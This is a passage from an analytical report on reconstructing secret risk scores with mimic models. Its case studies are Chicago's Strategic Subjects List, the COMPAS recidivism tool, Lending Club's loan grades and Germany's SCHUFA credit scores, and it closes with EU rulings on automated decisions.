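An error of 17.2 is small on a scale of 0 to 500, but the random forest copied the score more closely. The squared errors are 296 for the additive mimic and 196 for the forest, so about a third of the mimic's squared error comes from patterns in the 16 features that separate curves cannot capture. Adding joint terms for pairs of features removed only a small part of that third. Because the additive curves miss these patterns, they could mislead anyone who used them to explain one person's score, even though they correctly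 show which features matter.

### Reconstructions by a newspaper and a research group

The New York Times' *Inside the Algorithm That Tries to Predict Gun Violence in Chicago* (2017) describes a linear regression on the scores in the same data, which is in effect a linear mimic. The estimated score fell by about 40 points for every decade of age, and nobody over 30 had a score of 480 or more. Having been the victim of a shooting or an assault raised the score much more than arrests did. Gang affiliation, which applied to 16.3% of the people on the list, had barely any effect.

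The journalists called their estimates approximate because the police had not released everything the algorithm used, but they could predict the scores very accurately. Tan and colleagues found that replacing straight lines with flexible curves reduced the error only from 17.4 to 17.2 points, which helps to explain why a linear regression was enough. At 40 points per decade of age, an error of 17 points equals about four years.

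*How strategic is Chicago's Strategic Subjects List* (Posadas, 2017) reports a similar analysis by Upturn, a research group, in which age accounted for about 89% of the variance in the scores. Having been shot can still change one person's score considerably, but it explains little of the variation across nearly 400,000 people because few of them have been shot.

Police said they paid closer attention to people with scores of 250 or above. By Upturn's count, 72% of the 398,684 people in the file had scores over 250, as did 70% of the roughly 127,500 who had never been arrested or shot. The importance of age may also explain why these two shares are so close. The threshold of 250 lies in the range where Tan and colleagues found the curve nearly flat, so in absolute terms a person with a score of 300 was hardly more likely to be involved in a shooting than a person with a score of 200.

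Neither reconstruction included an outcome model. The New York Times reports that being a victim is far more predictive of future gun violence than an arrest for domestic violence or weapons possession, but a regression on the scores can show only that the algorithm gave victims more weight. Finding out whether victims were at greater risk requires a model trained on the shootings themselves.

Any model will seem better at forecasting than it is if the same shooting appears in the file both as part of a person's history and as the outcome to predict. The newspaper notes that the police regularly adjusted the scores, so someone with a score of 460 who was shot in April 2016 would probably score about 20 points higher by July. Such double counting could have inflated the outcome models' AUC of 0.95.

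The police never explained how they calculated one of the eight ingredients, the trend in each person's criminal activity. The trend is a number between −8.2 and 7.3, and Posadas found that it strongly influenced the score. A mimic can show how the score varies with the trend, but not what a person did to get a trend of 5 instead of −5.

The formula also changed while outsiders were studying it. Chicago Police Department (2016) stated that the score was in its fifth version and would soon move to a sixth. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) lists narcotics arrests and gang affiliation as inputs to Version 5 but not Version 6. The eight attributes in the released data match Version 5. The lead developer had already told the newspaper that the latest version no longer used those two inputs, so the reconstructions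 described an outdated formula.

### How the programme ended

The police told the inspector general in August 2019 that they planned to stop using these models, and they ended the programme on 1 November. According to the Chicago Office of Inspector General, the police had received $3.8 million in federal grants to develop the list and a related model that sorted people into risk tiers.

The office's announcement, *OIG Releases Advisory on the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models*, lists unreliable scores and poorly trained officers among its concerns. A mimic might have helped with the unreliable scores but not with the poor training, because it contains no information about what officers do with a score. The department used the scores to choose people for visits by police and outreach workers, who warned them of their risk and offered help. KSL's *Chicago police end effort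 to predict gun offenders, victims* adds that the scores appeared in arrest records and that police used them to select people for targeted busts.

A score's accuracy also does not show that the programme using it works. Posadas cites RAND Corporation research that found an early version did not appear to have reduced gun violence. The Chicago Police Department replied that RAND had not evaluated the prediction model. That was a reasonable defence of the model, but it did not address whether the programme worked.

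### What the known recipes can confirm

The two tests show that an additive mimic can identify the inputs of a real score without query access, and without assigning false effects to other features in the file. They do not show that it would do as well on a secret score, because both files contained all or nearly all of the ingredients. Tan and colleagues' statistical test for missing features found little sign of any in either file.

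If the Chicago file had left out age, a feature correlated with age could have had a steep curve even if the formula didn't use it, like floor area in the letting example. A flat curve is also ambiguous, as gang affiliation shows, because the developers may have used the feature but given it very little weight. That ambiguity hardly matters to someone who wants to know which features most affect the scores, but it could be decisive for a court that wants to know whether the formula uses a forbidden feature at all.

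Both scores were also close to simple sums. A secret score with strong interactions between its ingredients would be harder to copy, as the bicycle network was. Only the stop-and-frisk test checked the size of the effects, because the Chicago police published their score's ingredients but not the weights.

Neither test could check the second half of the method, the comparison with outcomes, against a known answer. Tan and colleagues knew how the weapon score was calculated, but nobody knows the true relationship between a suspicious bulge and the chance of a hidden weapon, or between age and the risk of a shooting. The tests therefore give more support to claims that a score depends on a feature than to claims that it gives the feature too much weight.

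An auditor could make the Chicago test harder by withholding age from both models. Since age is known to be an important input, the auditor could see which other curves change and whether the test for missing features detects that age is missing.

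## COMPAS, a secret recidivism score

The Chicago file contained nearly all the inputs to the city's police score. Outsiders have only some of the inputs to COMPAS, a score that American courts use to judge whether an offender will commit another crime. Researchers who tried to reconstruct COMPAS from those inputs have disagreed about what it depends on.

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) consists of a questionnaire and a program that turns the answers into scores. Courts consult these scores when deciding on pretrial release, sentences and parole. Northpointe, the private company that developed COMPAS, now does business as equivant. In its field guide, the company presents COMPAS as support for decisions about placing offenders in the community, to be combined with professional judgment. The two scores that matter here estimate the risk of any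 new crime and the risk of a violent one, each as a whole number from 1 to 10.

The weights COMPAS uses are secret. *Layered Opacity* (2022) quotes the Wisconsin Supreme Court's 2016 decision in *State v. Loomis*, which notes that Northpointe considers COMPAS a trade secret. The court rejected the defendant's challenge to the score on the grounds that it was only advisory.

Some of the design is public. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, reproduce a formula for the violence score from the company's guide for practitioners. In ordinary notation, it is

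$$V=-w_1\,\text{age}-w_2\,\text{age at first arrest}+w_3\,\text{violence}+w_4\,\text{work and education}+w_5\,\text{noncompliance}$$

The last three inputs are subscales, which the program calculates from answers to the questionnaire. The guide lists the questions used for each subscale but does not explain how the program combines them or give the weights. The questionnaire has 137 items, but equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* states that most of them describe a person's needs and are not used in the risk score. According to equivant's *Continuing the Conversation On Bias*, race is not an input either.

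### ProPublica's regression

In 2016, the investigative newsroom ProPublica made the first widely read attempt to work out what drives the scores. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains that the reporters chose Broward County because Florida has strong open-records laws. The sheriff's office gave them the scores of all 18,610 people it had assessed in 2013 and 2014. They kept the 11,757 assessed before trial, downloaded about 80,000 criminal records, and matched the two sets by name and date of birth. When they checked 400 cases, 3.75% of the matches were wrong. The reporters did not have defendants' answers to the questionnaire.

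They then fitted a logistic regression to the scores of 6,172 people to predict whether COMPAS rated someone medium or high (5 to 10) rather than low (1 to 4). The regression was in effect a simple, readable mimic of COMPAS, although the reporters did not use that term. The main weights, in log-odds, were as follows.

| Feature | Weight |
|---|---|
| Baseline | −1.526 |
| Under 25 (compared with 25 to 45) | +1.308 |
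| Over 45 (compared with 25 to 45) | −1.356 |
| Black (compared with white) | +0.477 |
| Female | +0.221 |
| Each prior offence | +0.269 |
| Charged with a misdemeanour, not a felony | −0.311 |
| New arrest within two years | +0.686 |

ProPublica summarised the race weight by saying that Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a higher score, other factors being equal. The weights give this figure for a man between 25 and 45 with a felony charge, no prior offences and no later arrest. His chance of a medium or high score is 17.9% if he is white and 25.9% if he is Black. For a man under 25 with three prior offences, the chances are 64.3% and 74.4%, a relative difference of only 16%. The race weight multiplies the odds by 1.61 in both cases. ProPublica's corresponding figure for the violence score was 77%.

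The regression is a crude copy of COMPAS. It treats scores of 5 and 10 as the same result and puts everyone into three age groups. It also includes whether a person was arrested again after being scored, which could not have affected the score. ProPublica added this to compare people whose later records were the same. This resembles Tan and colleagues' use of a mimic and a separate outcome model.

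Most of the public argument was about different figures. Among people who were not arrested again, COMPAS had given a medium or high score to 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white ones. But among people with such a score, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white ones were arrested again, so a given rating meant roughly the same for both groups. ProPublica reported that Northpointe disputed its analysis, and *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, a rejoinder to ProPublica, concluded that the charge of racial bias was based on faulty statistics. *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) credits the investigation with helping to drive research on algorithmic fairness. But error rates can be calculated from the scores and arrests alone, so they reveal little about what is in the formula.

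### The mimic and the arrests

Tan and colleagues applied their method to ProPublica's data, comparing an additive model that mimics the score with an additive model that predicts new arrests. The number of prior offences had closely matching effects in the two models, as did age between 20 and 70.

The mimic and the outcome model disagreed about age, race and sex. For people aged 18 and 19, the mimic predicted a low score, but the outcome model predicted the highest risk of any age. Their age curves also differed above 70. The mimic rated African Americans and women as riskier than their arrests justified, and white people and men as less risky.

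ProPublica's simpler figures support the result for women. In its regression, women were more likely than men with similar records to get a medium or high score. Among defendants COMPAS rated high-risk, 47.5% of the women and 61.2% of the men reoffended within two years. Northpointe offers a separate test for women, but Broward County did not use it.

Tan and colleagues list several possible explanations and do not choose between them. One is a lack of data. Of the fewer than 7,000 people in the file, only 3% (about 200) were between 18 and 20, and only 0.5% (about 35) were over 70. The developers may also have deliberately kept the formula simple for the oldest group because outcomes at that age vary so much.

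Another possibility is that COMPAS cannot represent interactions. When Tan and colleagues let the outcome model include pairs of features, being very young interacted strongly with sex, the seriousness of the charge and the length of stay in jail. A formula that had to use the same age effect for all teenagers might have a low one because some are low-risk. Finally, COMPAS may use features that the file doesn't contain.

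A shortage of cases is unlikely to explain the difference on race, because ProPublica's regression sample included 3,175 Black and 2,103 white defendants. Missing features are a more serious worry, and there are good reasons to think many are missing.

### How poorly the mimics copied the score

Tan and colleagues tried four kinds of model on COMPAS, with these results.

| Kind of model | Error in copying the score (RMSE) | Accuracy on new arrests (AUC) |
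|---|---|---|
| Linear | 2.11 | 0.73 |
| Additive | 2.01 | 0.74 |
| Additive with pairs | 2.00 | 0.75 |
| Random forest | 2.02 | 0.73 |

An error of 2 is large on a scale from 1 to 10, enough to move someone from a 4, which COMPAS labels low, to a 6, which it labels medium. If all ten scores were equally common, guessing the average for everyone would give an error of 2.87, and the additive mimic would account for only about half of the variance in the scores.

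A closer copy of the COMPAS score would have required more facts about each person. The random forest copied the score no better than the additive mimic did, although it had copied the Chicago score better. Training on more people would not have helped much either. When Tan and colleagues added another 3,000 people who had scores but no outcomes to the mimic's training data, the error fell only from 2.0 to 1.98. When they trained it on just 1,000 people, the error rose only to 2.1.

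Some of the scores may also be wrong. Rudin and colleagues list people with long records who received the lowest possible violence score, including one with 22 arrests and 40 charges. Apart from age, nothing in the published formula can lower a score, so missing answers could explain a score that looks too high but not one that looks too low. They therefore suspect that someone entered these records wrongly or left them out. A mimic could not reproduce a score that COMPAS had calculated from a data-entry error.

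A mimic with this much error is of little use to an individual defendant. In a draft of the same paper, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) describe Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner who was denied parole after someone entered wrong data for his COMPAS score. He found the mistake but could not show that it had changed the score, because he did not know the formula. He could not have used a mimic that is typically off by two points to determine whether it had.

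### A test for missing features

Tan and colleagues devised a test for whether a dataset lacks an important input. It checks whether the mimic model and the outcome model tend to make large errors on the same people.

Suppose the letting company knows which tenants have unpaid debts but the investigator's file doesn't show this. One tenant in ten has them. The company's score adds 10 points for debts, and 60% of these tenants pay late, compared with 20% of the others. The mimic can only add the average, 1 point, to everyone's score, so it is 9 points too low for tenants with debts and 1 point too high for the rest. The outcome model gives everyone a 24% chance of paying late. Its average error is 0.55 for tenants with debts and 0.34 for the others. Both models do worse on tenants with debts, so the sizes of their errors are correlated, with a coefficient of 0.28.

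The table below gives 95% confidence intervals for the real scores. Pearson's correlation measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line, while Spearman's and Kendall's use only their rank order. The last column gives the full range for the stop-and-frisk weapon score and for the loan ratings of Lending Club, an online lender.

| Measure | COMPAS | Chicago | Stop-and-frisk and Lending Club |
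|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson | 0.10 to 0.13 | 0.00 to 0.01 | 0.00 to 0.03 |
| Spearman | 0.10 to 0.14 | 0.01 to 0.03 | −0.03 to 0.01 |
| Kendall | 0.08 to 0.10 | 0.01 to 0.02 | −0.02 to 0.01 |

Only COMPAS has a clearly positive correlation. Tan and colleagues conclude that ProPublica's data probably lack at least one key input, which is consistent with the poor fidelity of every mimic.

The errors could correlate for other reasons. Both models may do badly on uncommon groups, such as defendants over 70. If the score and the arrests depend on the same interaction, two additive models will both miss it, though the random forest's results make this unlikely for COMPAS. A wrong date of birth in the file would cause errors in both models.

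A less obvious cause is that yes/no outcomes are hardest to predict for people at medium risk. If a model gives someone a 50% risk, its error is 0.5 whatever happens, but for people with a 10% risk the average error is 0.18. The mimic's errors may also be largest in the middle of the scale, because it can miss a 1 or a 10 in only one direction. The sizes of the two models' errors would then be correlated even if no inputs were missing. This effect is probably weak, because the other three scores also predict yes/no outcomes and show almost no correlation. An auditor could still avoid it by comparing the direction of the errors as well as their size, since a missing input that raises both the score and the real risk makes both models err in the same direction.

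A correlation near zero doesn't prove that a file is complete. The test can't detect an input that affects the score but is unrelated to the outcome. It can also miss an important input that divides people evenly. If half of all tenants had debts, the mimic would be off by 5 points for every tenant, so the size of its error couldn't correlate with anything.

### Isolating the effect of age

Rudin, Wang and Coker think Tan and colleagues probably chose the right form for COMPAS, a sum of separate curves. But they object that a mimic fitted to incomplete data gives wrong curves even for the features that are present. If young people tend to give certain answers to the questionnaire and those answers are missing from the data, the mimic's age curve includes the effect of those answers on the score.

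They tried to avoid this by first working out the age term from the published design. They used the raw score, which the program calculates before converting it to the 1-to-10 scale. Their argument has five steps.

1. The raw score is a sum with one term per input.
2. Apart from the two age terms, no term is ever negative, because a worse record or a riskier answer should only raise the score.
3. Age at first arrest lowers the score most when it equals the person's current age, which means that this is the first arrest.
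4. A person with a first arrest and the least risky value on every subscale therefore has the lowest possible score for that age, and this score depends on age alone.
5. If the file contains such a person at most ages, the lowest score at each age traces the effect of age.

Rudin and colleagues found a bend in these lowest scores, which would lie on a straight line if the formula in the company's guide were literally correct. They fitted joined line segments to the violence scores of 92 people, and the score fell by the following amounts.

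| Age | Fall in the raw violence score per year of age |
|---|---|
| Under 21.8 | 0.205 |
| 21.8 to 34.5 | 0.070 |
| 34.5 to 47.9 | 0.040 |
| Over 47.9 | 0.026 |

The score difference is 0.41 between ages 18 and 20 but only 0.05 between 60 and 62. The analysis of the general score used 100 people. That score falls more evenly with age, by 0.056 a year up to 33, 0.033 a year until about 50 and 0.021 a year after that.

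With this approach, missing answers don't distort the result, even if they are related to age, because the people it relies on have zero for all those terms. Its weakness is step 5, because the researchers had no answers to the 12 questions about work and education and so could not check that the file contained people of every age with the least risky answers. If hardly any 18-year-old has a steady job and a finished education, the lowest score at 18 includes some points for work and education, and the age curve looks steeper there than it is.

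This curve contradicts the mimic, which gave 18- and 19-year-olds a low risk. Other evidence is closer to Rudin and colleagues' result. ProPublica found that people under 25 were 2.5 times as likely to get a medium or high score as people between 25 and 45. According to Prison Policy Initiative's *Breaking open the “black box”* (2018), Megan Stevenson and Christopher Slobogin reconstructed the violence score and attributed about 60% of it to age. In their data, 18-year-olds scored twice as high, on average, as 40-year-olds. The mimic's dip for the youngest is probably not part of the formula, although these studies don't all concern the same score. If the age term is highest for the youngest, the dip must come from chance among about 200 people or from something missing in the file.

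### Does the score depend on race?

Rudin, Wang and Coker argue that a wrong assumption about age can create a false race effect. In an invented example, a score depends only on age and gives 6 points to a 27-year-old and 4 to a 43-year-old. Of the Black defendants between 25 and 45, 60% are 27 and 40% are 43, and for white defendants these shares are reversed. The average score is 5.2 for Black defendants and 4.8 for white defendants. If a regression includes age only as the range 25 to 45, the difference of 0.4 will appear as an effect of race.

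ProPublica used these broad groups, and race is correlated with age in the Broward data. Rudin and colleagues estimate that the raw general score falls by 0.87 between the ages of 25 and 45, a drop that ProPublica's model does not capture. In their 2018 draft, they wrongly stated that ProPublica assumed a linear effect of age, which they corrected in the journal version. The mistake was easy to trace because ProPublica had published its model, and Rudin and colleagues give this as one argument for publishing the COMPAS formula too.

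To test whether the score depended on race, Rudin and colleagues subtracted their age curve from each raw score. They then tried to predict the remainder using criminal history and the other available features, first without race and then with it.

| Kind of model | General score, without race | General score, with race | Violence score, without race | Violence score, with race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
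| Linear | 0.573 | 0.562 | 0.472 | 0.464 |
| Random forest | 0.533 | 0.524 | 0.460 | 0.447 |
| Boosted trees | 0.521 | 0.506 | 0.452 | 0.443 |
| Support vector machine | 0.524 | 0.514 | 0.462 | 0.447 |

Adding race reduces these RMSEs by only 2% to 3%, so the researchers hypothesise that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a small change in RMSE can hide a noticeable difference between groups. If there were two groups of equal size, an average gap of about 0.22 between their raw general scores would be enough to account for the linear model's improvement in RMSE from 0.573 to 0.562. The age term falls by the same amount between ages 18 and 22. The calculation is rough, since the file has more than two racial groups and they differ in size, but it shows that the two columns can be close even if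 race has some effect.

ProPublica's three age groups cannot explain the whole disagreement either. Tan and colleagues' mimic could fit a curve of any shape to age, and its race term still differed from the outcome model's. Rerunning ProPublica's regression with a flexible age curve would show how much of the 45%, if any, depends on the age groups, but not whether the rest comes from the formula or from inputs missing from the file.

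Rudin and colleagues also found that criminal history had surprisingly little influence on what remained of the COMPAS score after they subtracted the effect of age. That seems to conflict with the mimic, which gave prior offences about as much weight as the arrests justified. The mimic may have used prior offences as a substitute for related answers on the questionnaire. The conflict may also arise because Rudin and colleagues measured criminal history differently from COMPAS, as its maker soon pointed out.

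### The maker's reply

Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza replied for Northpointe in the same journal, the *Harvard Data Science Review*. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) quote and answer the reply's main points in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*.

Jackson and Mendoza said that the formula in the guide was an informal description for practitioners and was not meant to cover transformations of the variables. Rudin and colleagues replied that it was an equation, and that a reporter or official could easily take it literally. The company's answer makes Rudin and colleagues' conjecture about age more plausible, because a transformed age variable would produce that kind of bend.

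Rudin and colleagues had argued that nothing else in the score depended on age, because they could predict the rest of the score about equally well with and without it. Jackson and Mendoza also objected to this test, since both versions included age at first arrest, which carries much of the same information as age. Rudin and colleagues replied that they had looked for an effect of age at first arrest and found none.

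The most useful correction concerned criminal history. COMPAS counts arrests, but the researchers had counted charges, and one arrest can lead to several charges. When they repeated the analysis with arrests, criminal history had a somewhat clearer relationship with the score, so their earlier finding of a weak effect may have come partly from using the wrong count. A feature defined slightly differently from the one in the model can mislead an outsider much as a missing feature can.

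The company says COMPAS is a logistic regression on a small set of transformed features. If so, it is a black box only because it is secret. Jackson and Mendoza added that every agency using COMPAS already has full access to its variables and logic. Rudin and colleagues replied that the people COMPAS scores do not have this access. They also reported that the company was trying to make its model public under a patent, which they called a big change.

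The company has continued to defend COMPAS. The teaching case *COMPAS and the Fairness Wars* lists a 2024 publication by equivant Supervision titled *Debunking Misconceptions About the COMPAS Core Instrument*. Rodà (2025) re-examines each side's arguments and evidence. COMPAS also has uses beyond those in the Broward dispute. *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center* studies its performance at a New Mexico jail that had last validated it in 2020, and discusses how such tools can help administrators anticipate misconduct and assign housing.

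### Reading a race term when race was not an input

Tan and colleagues included race and sex in their mimics even when the developers had left them out. They argue that removing race from a model's inputs doesn't remove bias, because other features, such as income or education, carry some of the same information. Removing race mainly makes the bias harder to find, because the bias spreads over those features. If the mimic includes race, part of the bias can show up in the race term.

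A race term above zero is therefore compatible with equivant's statement that COMPAS does not use race, because the formula may contain a proxy, an input that partly stands in for race. For example, the questionnaire asks how hard it is to find a job that pays above the minimum wage, and Rudin and colleagues regard such questions as proxies for a person's social and economic position. *Layered Opacity* argues that the factors in such tools effectively criminalise poverty.

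The term can also reflect an input that most people would accept but that the file lacks. COMPAS's general score has a subscale for substance abuse, and ProPublica's data contain none of its ten questions. If the average answers differ between racial groups, the mimic will assign the difference to race, just as the regression in the age example did. An investigator cannot distinguish this from a proxy using the mimic alone, because both are missing inputs that correlate with race. Whether one of them is an unfair stand-in for race depends partly on what a court ought to consider. With the questionnaire answers, she could at least see which questions account for the term.

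If the data include a proxy for race, the mimic's race term can be zero even though the score treats racial groups very differently. For example, the mimic of an additive score that uses only income needs no race term, because the income curve reproduces the score completely. Tan and colleagues treat a flat race curve as evidence that the teacher neither used race nor was biased by it, but this inference is safe only if no other feature stands in for race. An investigator can check by fitting a second mimic without the suspected proxies and seeing whether race then gets a weight.

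Bias can also enter through the labels. If the records overstate one group's crimes, a model trained on them will give too much weight to features common in that group. A mimic can then have a race term even though the developers followed their data faithfully.

### Arrests are not crimes

ProPublica counted people as recidivists if they were arrested again within two years, which closely follows Northpointe's own definitions. *Predicting Crime*, a data-science tutorial that uses ProPublica's data, warns that committing another crime is very different from being charged with one. Police don't discover every crime, and they arrest some innocent people.

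Suppose two groups each commit 100 crimes, but the police make an arrest for 40 of them in the first group and 20 in the second. The first group looks twice as criminal in the arrest data. A risk score and an outcome model trained on that data will both rate its members as riskier. Comparing the mimic model with the outcome model will then show no gap, although the score is unfair to the first group. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that discrimination may have affected the outcomes in their data. If the arrests overstate the crimes of African Americans, COMPAS overrates their risk by more than the measured gap.

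The score can also affect later arrests. Broward County uses COMPAS mainly to decide whom to hold before trial, and people in jail have little opportunity to commit crimes outside. Detention can make high-risk people look safer than they are, just as intensive treatment made asthmatics look safe in the pneumonia data. ProPublica accounted for this in some analyses by leaving out time in custody.

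*It's COMPASlicated* (Bao, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) examines how researchers came to use ProPublica's data as a standard benchmark for fairness algorithms. An algorithm can do well on this benchmark by predicting arrests evenly across groups, even if it doesn't predict crimes evenly.

The same problem occurs in medicine. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied a commercial score that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The score predicted treatment costs as a measure of illness. Less was spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so at any given score the Black patients were sicker. The score predicted costs well for both groups, so comparing it with an outcome model trained on costs would have revealed little wrong. The researchers found the bias because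 they also had direct measures of health, such as the number of chronic illnesses, to compare with the score.

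## Loan grades and credit scores

A lender's records are less ambiguous than arrest records, because a lender knows whether each borrower repaid. Lending Club, an online company that matches borrowers with individual lenders, published records of its loans and the grade it gave each one, but not the model behind the grades. Tan and colleagues studied loans from 2007 to 2011 that had matured, so the records showed which borrowers had defaulted. The researchers did not know the model's form or inputs, but thought the published records were similar to the company's training data.

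The grades run from A1 to G5, with five steps for each letter. The researchers numbered the grades from 2 to 36 and fitted the same four kinds of model as for COMPAS.

| Kind of model | Error in copying the grade (RMSE) | Squared error | Accuracy on defaults (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 3.27 | 10.7 | 0.69 |
| Additive | 2.60 | 6.8 | 0.69 |
| Additive with pairs | 2.52 | 6.4 | 0.69 |
| Random forest | 2.48 | 6.2 | 0.68 |

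Replacing straight lines with curves removed 37% of the squared error. Joint terms for pairs of features removed another 4% of the original error, and the random forest, which can combine many features, removed only 2% more. The hidden grade is therefore probably mostly a sum of the features' separate effects, some of which are nonlinear. In Chicago, by contrast, curves barely improved on straight lines, and the forest did much better than both.

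A stronger model than the forest might still find more interactions. In the pneumonia paper, a neural network predicted the risk score on a dataset of online loans with about a fifth less error than the additive model trained to mimic it.

The model with curves predicted defaults no better than the linear model, which also had an AUC of 0.69. Some of the bends in the curves for the loan grade may therefore come from the company's own rules, such as an income cut-off, rather than from borrowers' behavior. This is only weak evidence, because AUC measures only ranking and defaults are hard to predict from these records.

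Even the forest was typically off by two and a half steps, or half a letter. The test for missing features gave no evidence that the file lacked an important input, but it can miss inputs unrelated to default. Changes to the formula could also explain some of the error. Lending Club says it refreshes its models periodically, so the file probably mixes grades from several versions.

### Mortgages in 2007 and 2008

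In the outcome model, having a mortgage raised the risk of default more in 2007 and 2008, around the time of the American housing crisis, than from 2009 onwards. The joint term for year and home ownership reached 0.2 in log-odds, which would raise a 15% risk of default to 17.7%. The effect was much weaker in the mimic, which was trained on grades that the researchers had first converted to the same scale.

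Tan and colleagues suggest that Lending Club may have updated its model conservatively, so that the grades lagged behind the economy. Hindsight could also produce the same gap, because the company graded each loan before making it, while the outcome model was trained on defaults that came later. In early 2007, even a lender that updated its model every day would have had no defaults from the crisis to learn from.

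An investigator could separate these explanations by training an outcome model for each year only on defaults that had already happened when the company graded that year's loans. If the mortgage effect were missing from that model too, faster updating would not have helped.

Lending Club may also have become stricter. The file covers only loans the company financed, so if it rejected the riskiest mortgage holders after 2008, those it accepted would look safer even if mortgages were as risky as before.

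### A credit file built from donations

Outsiders have no such file for SCHUFA, a private company and Germany's largest credit bureau. According to *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by vzbv, the federation of German consumer organisations, SCHUFA holds data on about 68 million people, nearly the whole adult population. Companies regularly check these data when someone opens a bank account or signs a mobile phone contract. German courts have treated SCHUFA's scoring formula as a trade secret, according to Köppen's *Why Algorithmic Accountability Reporting Is So Important* (2020).

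In 2018, two non-profit groups tried to collect audit data from volunteers through a project called OpenSCHUFA. Volunteers requested a free copy of their own credit record, then scanned or photographed the main table and uploaded it. According to AlgorithmWatch's *OpenSCHUFA*, the website also asked for each volunteer's age, gender, country of birth, income and postcode, and about children, recent moves, loans and missed payments. Volunteers could skip any of these questions.

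The other group, the Open Knowledge Foundation (2018), counted more than 30,000 requests to SCHUFA but only about 3,000 donations. SCHUFA sent the records on paper, which took weeks. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *What a report from Germany teaches us about investigating algorithms* (2019), the organisers had not collected email addresses, to protect donors' privacy, so they could not remind anyone to upload a record when it arrived.

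Data journalists at *Der Spiegel* and the broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk used text-recognition software to turn the pictures into a dataset. According to Elmer's *Algorithms in the Spotlight*, they had about 2,800 records, though other accounts put the number analysed nearer 2,000. They reported four main findings.

- Older people, women and people who moved less often tended to have better scores.
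- For almost a quarter of the donors, SCHUFA held at most three pieces of business information.
- Some people had poor scores although SCHUFA held nothing negative about them, such as an unpaid debt.
- SCHUFA kept several versions of its scores in use at once, and the same person could do well on one and badly on another. AlgorithmWatch's *SCHUFA, a black box* mentions a case in which versions 2 and 3 differed by up to 10%.

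The finding about versions is the most reliable because it comes from comparing two scores for the same person, so it does not depend on who chose to donate. It matters because a bank that had not switched to the newer version might refuse a customer whom another bank would accept.

The finding about poor scores is harder to interpret. The Open Knowledge Foundation concluded that if people without debts or defaults get bad scores, the procedure is broken. But a credit score estimates a probability. People with very short credit histories may default more often than average, so low scores for them could be accurate even though most of them will pay. The journalists could not check this or train an outcome model because the donated records did not include which donors later defaulted.

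The project did not recover the formula either. The Open Knowledge Foundation said the data could not show exactly how age, gender and moves affected the score, or whether SCHUFA used them separately or in combination. When the newsletter *Conversations with Data* interviewed the data team at the news site *SPIEGEL ONLINE*, Elmer advised other reporters not to expect to deconstruct an algorithm completely, and to study its effects on people instead.

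The closest work to a SCHUFA mimic is *MA Social bias in scoring*, by a master's student with the username waackph. The student fitted a linear regression and a more flexible model, a Gaussian process, to the donated scores for banks and mail-order companies. There was strong evidence that scores improved with age. Women had slightly better scores than men in some older versions, but the difference almost vanished in version 3. Living in eastern Germany had no clear effect.

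One model showed age mattering more in version 3 of the bank score than in version 2, and the other showed it mattering less. Age was also associated with income, employment and family status, so part of its effect could come from other facts that SCHUFA held. The result for women helps correct the journalists' summary, since it suggests that an advantage in the data as a whole may come mainly from versions that SCHUFA was about to retire.

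### How volunteers can distort a mimic

Kreditwesen's *Neue Diskussion um die Schufa-Scores*, an article in a German banking journal, pointed out that nobody had worked out the formula and quoted SCHUFA's calculation that the sample covered 0.0042% of the people in its files. That percentage is a weak objection because a mimic needs enough cases, not a large share of the population. The COMPAS mimic performed only slightly worse when trained on 1,000 people. The article's stronger objection is that donors came mainly from certain parts of society, as the organisers themselves admitted.

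The mimic's curves are uncertain for groups with few people in the data. If hardly any pensioners donate, the age curve at pensioners' ages is based on only a few records. The problem is worse when people's decision to donate depends on the score itself.

Suppose a score is 85 for people with a certain entry in their record and 95 for everyone else, and age has no effect. Half of 1,000 younger people and half of 1,000 older people have the entry, but the file of donated data does not show the entry. Among younger people, 10% donate their data, whatever their score. Older people donate mostly when a low score annoys them, so 6% of those who score 85 donate and 2% of those who score 95 do.

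| | Donors with 95 | Donors with 85 | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger people | 50 | 50 | 90 |
| Older people | 10 | 30 | 87.5 |

A mimic trained on these donors would subtract 2.5 points for being older, although the score ignores age. Testing it on held-out donors would not reveal the mistake, because they volunteered in the same way. If the file included the missing entry, the mimic could reproduce every score from it and the false age effect would disappear. Self-selection is therefore most harmful when features are also missing, and both were concerns for OpenSCHUFA.

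The organisers had planned to correct the imbalance by appealing to groups with too few donors. They gave up when the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018. SCHUFA then began sending people reports that contained less information and no longer listed scores from several versions, so the organisers could not use them.

### What European law requires

The GDPR also gives people subject to an automated decision the right to demand "meaningful information about the logic involved", which OpenSCHUFA's donors might have found useful. A credit bureau could try to avoid providing this information by arguing that it only calculates a score and that the bank makes the decision.

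The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), closed most of that gap in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023, case C-634/21), in which SCHUFA took part. The court ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives the score "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. The GDPR prohibits such decisions in principle but allows exceptions. As the law firm Michalsons explains, the judges sent the case back to a court in Wiesbaden to decide whether German law contained a valid exception.

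The phrase "draws strongly" is open to dispute. If a bank combines the score with a customer's salary and account history, it may be unclear whether the score determined the decision. vzbv complains that nobody has yet defined in general terms when a score has this much influence.

The 2023 judgment also left open how much a bureau must explain. The EU court answered that question in February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract because she had failed an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. One Austrian court had already found that the bureau failed to explain the logic of the check, and another asked the EU court what the bureau had to do in practice.

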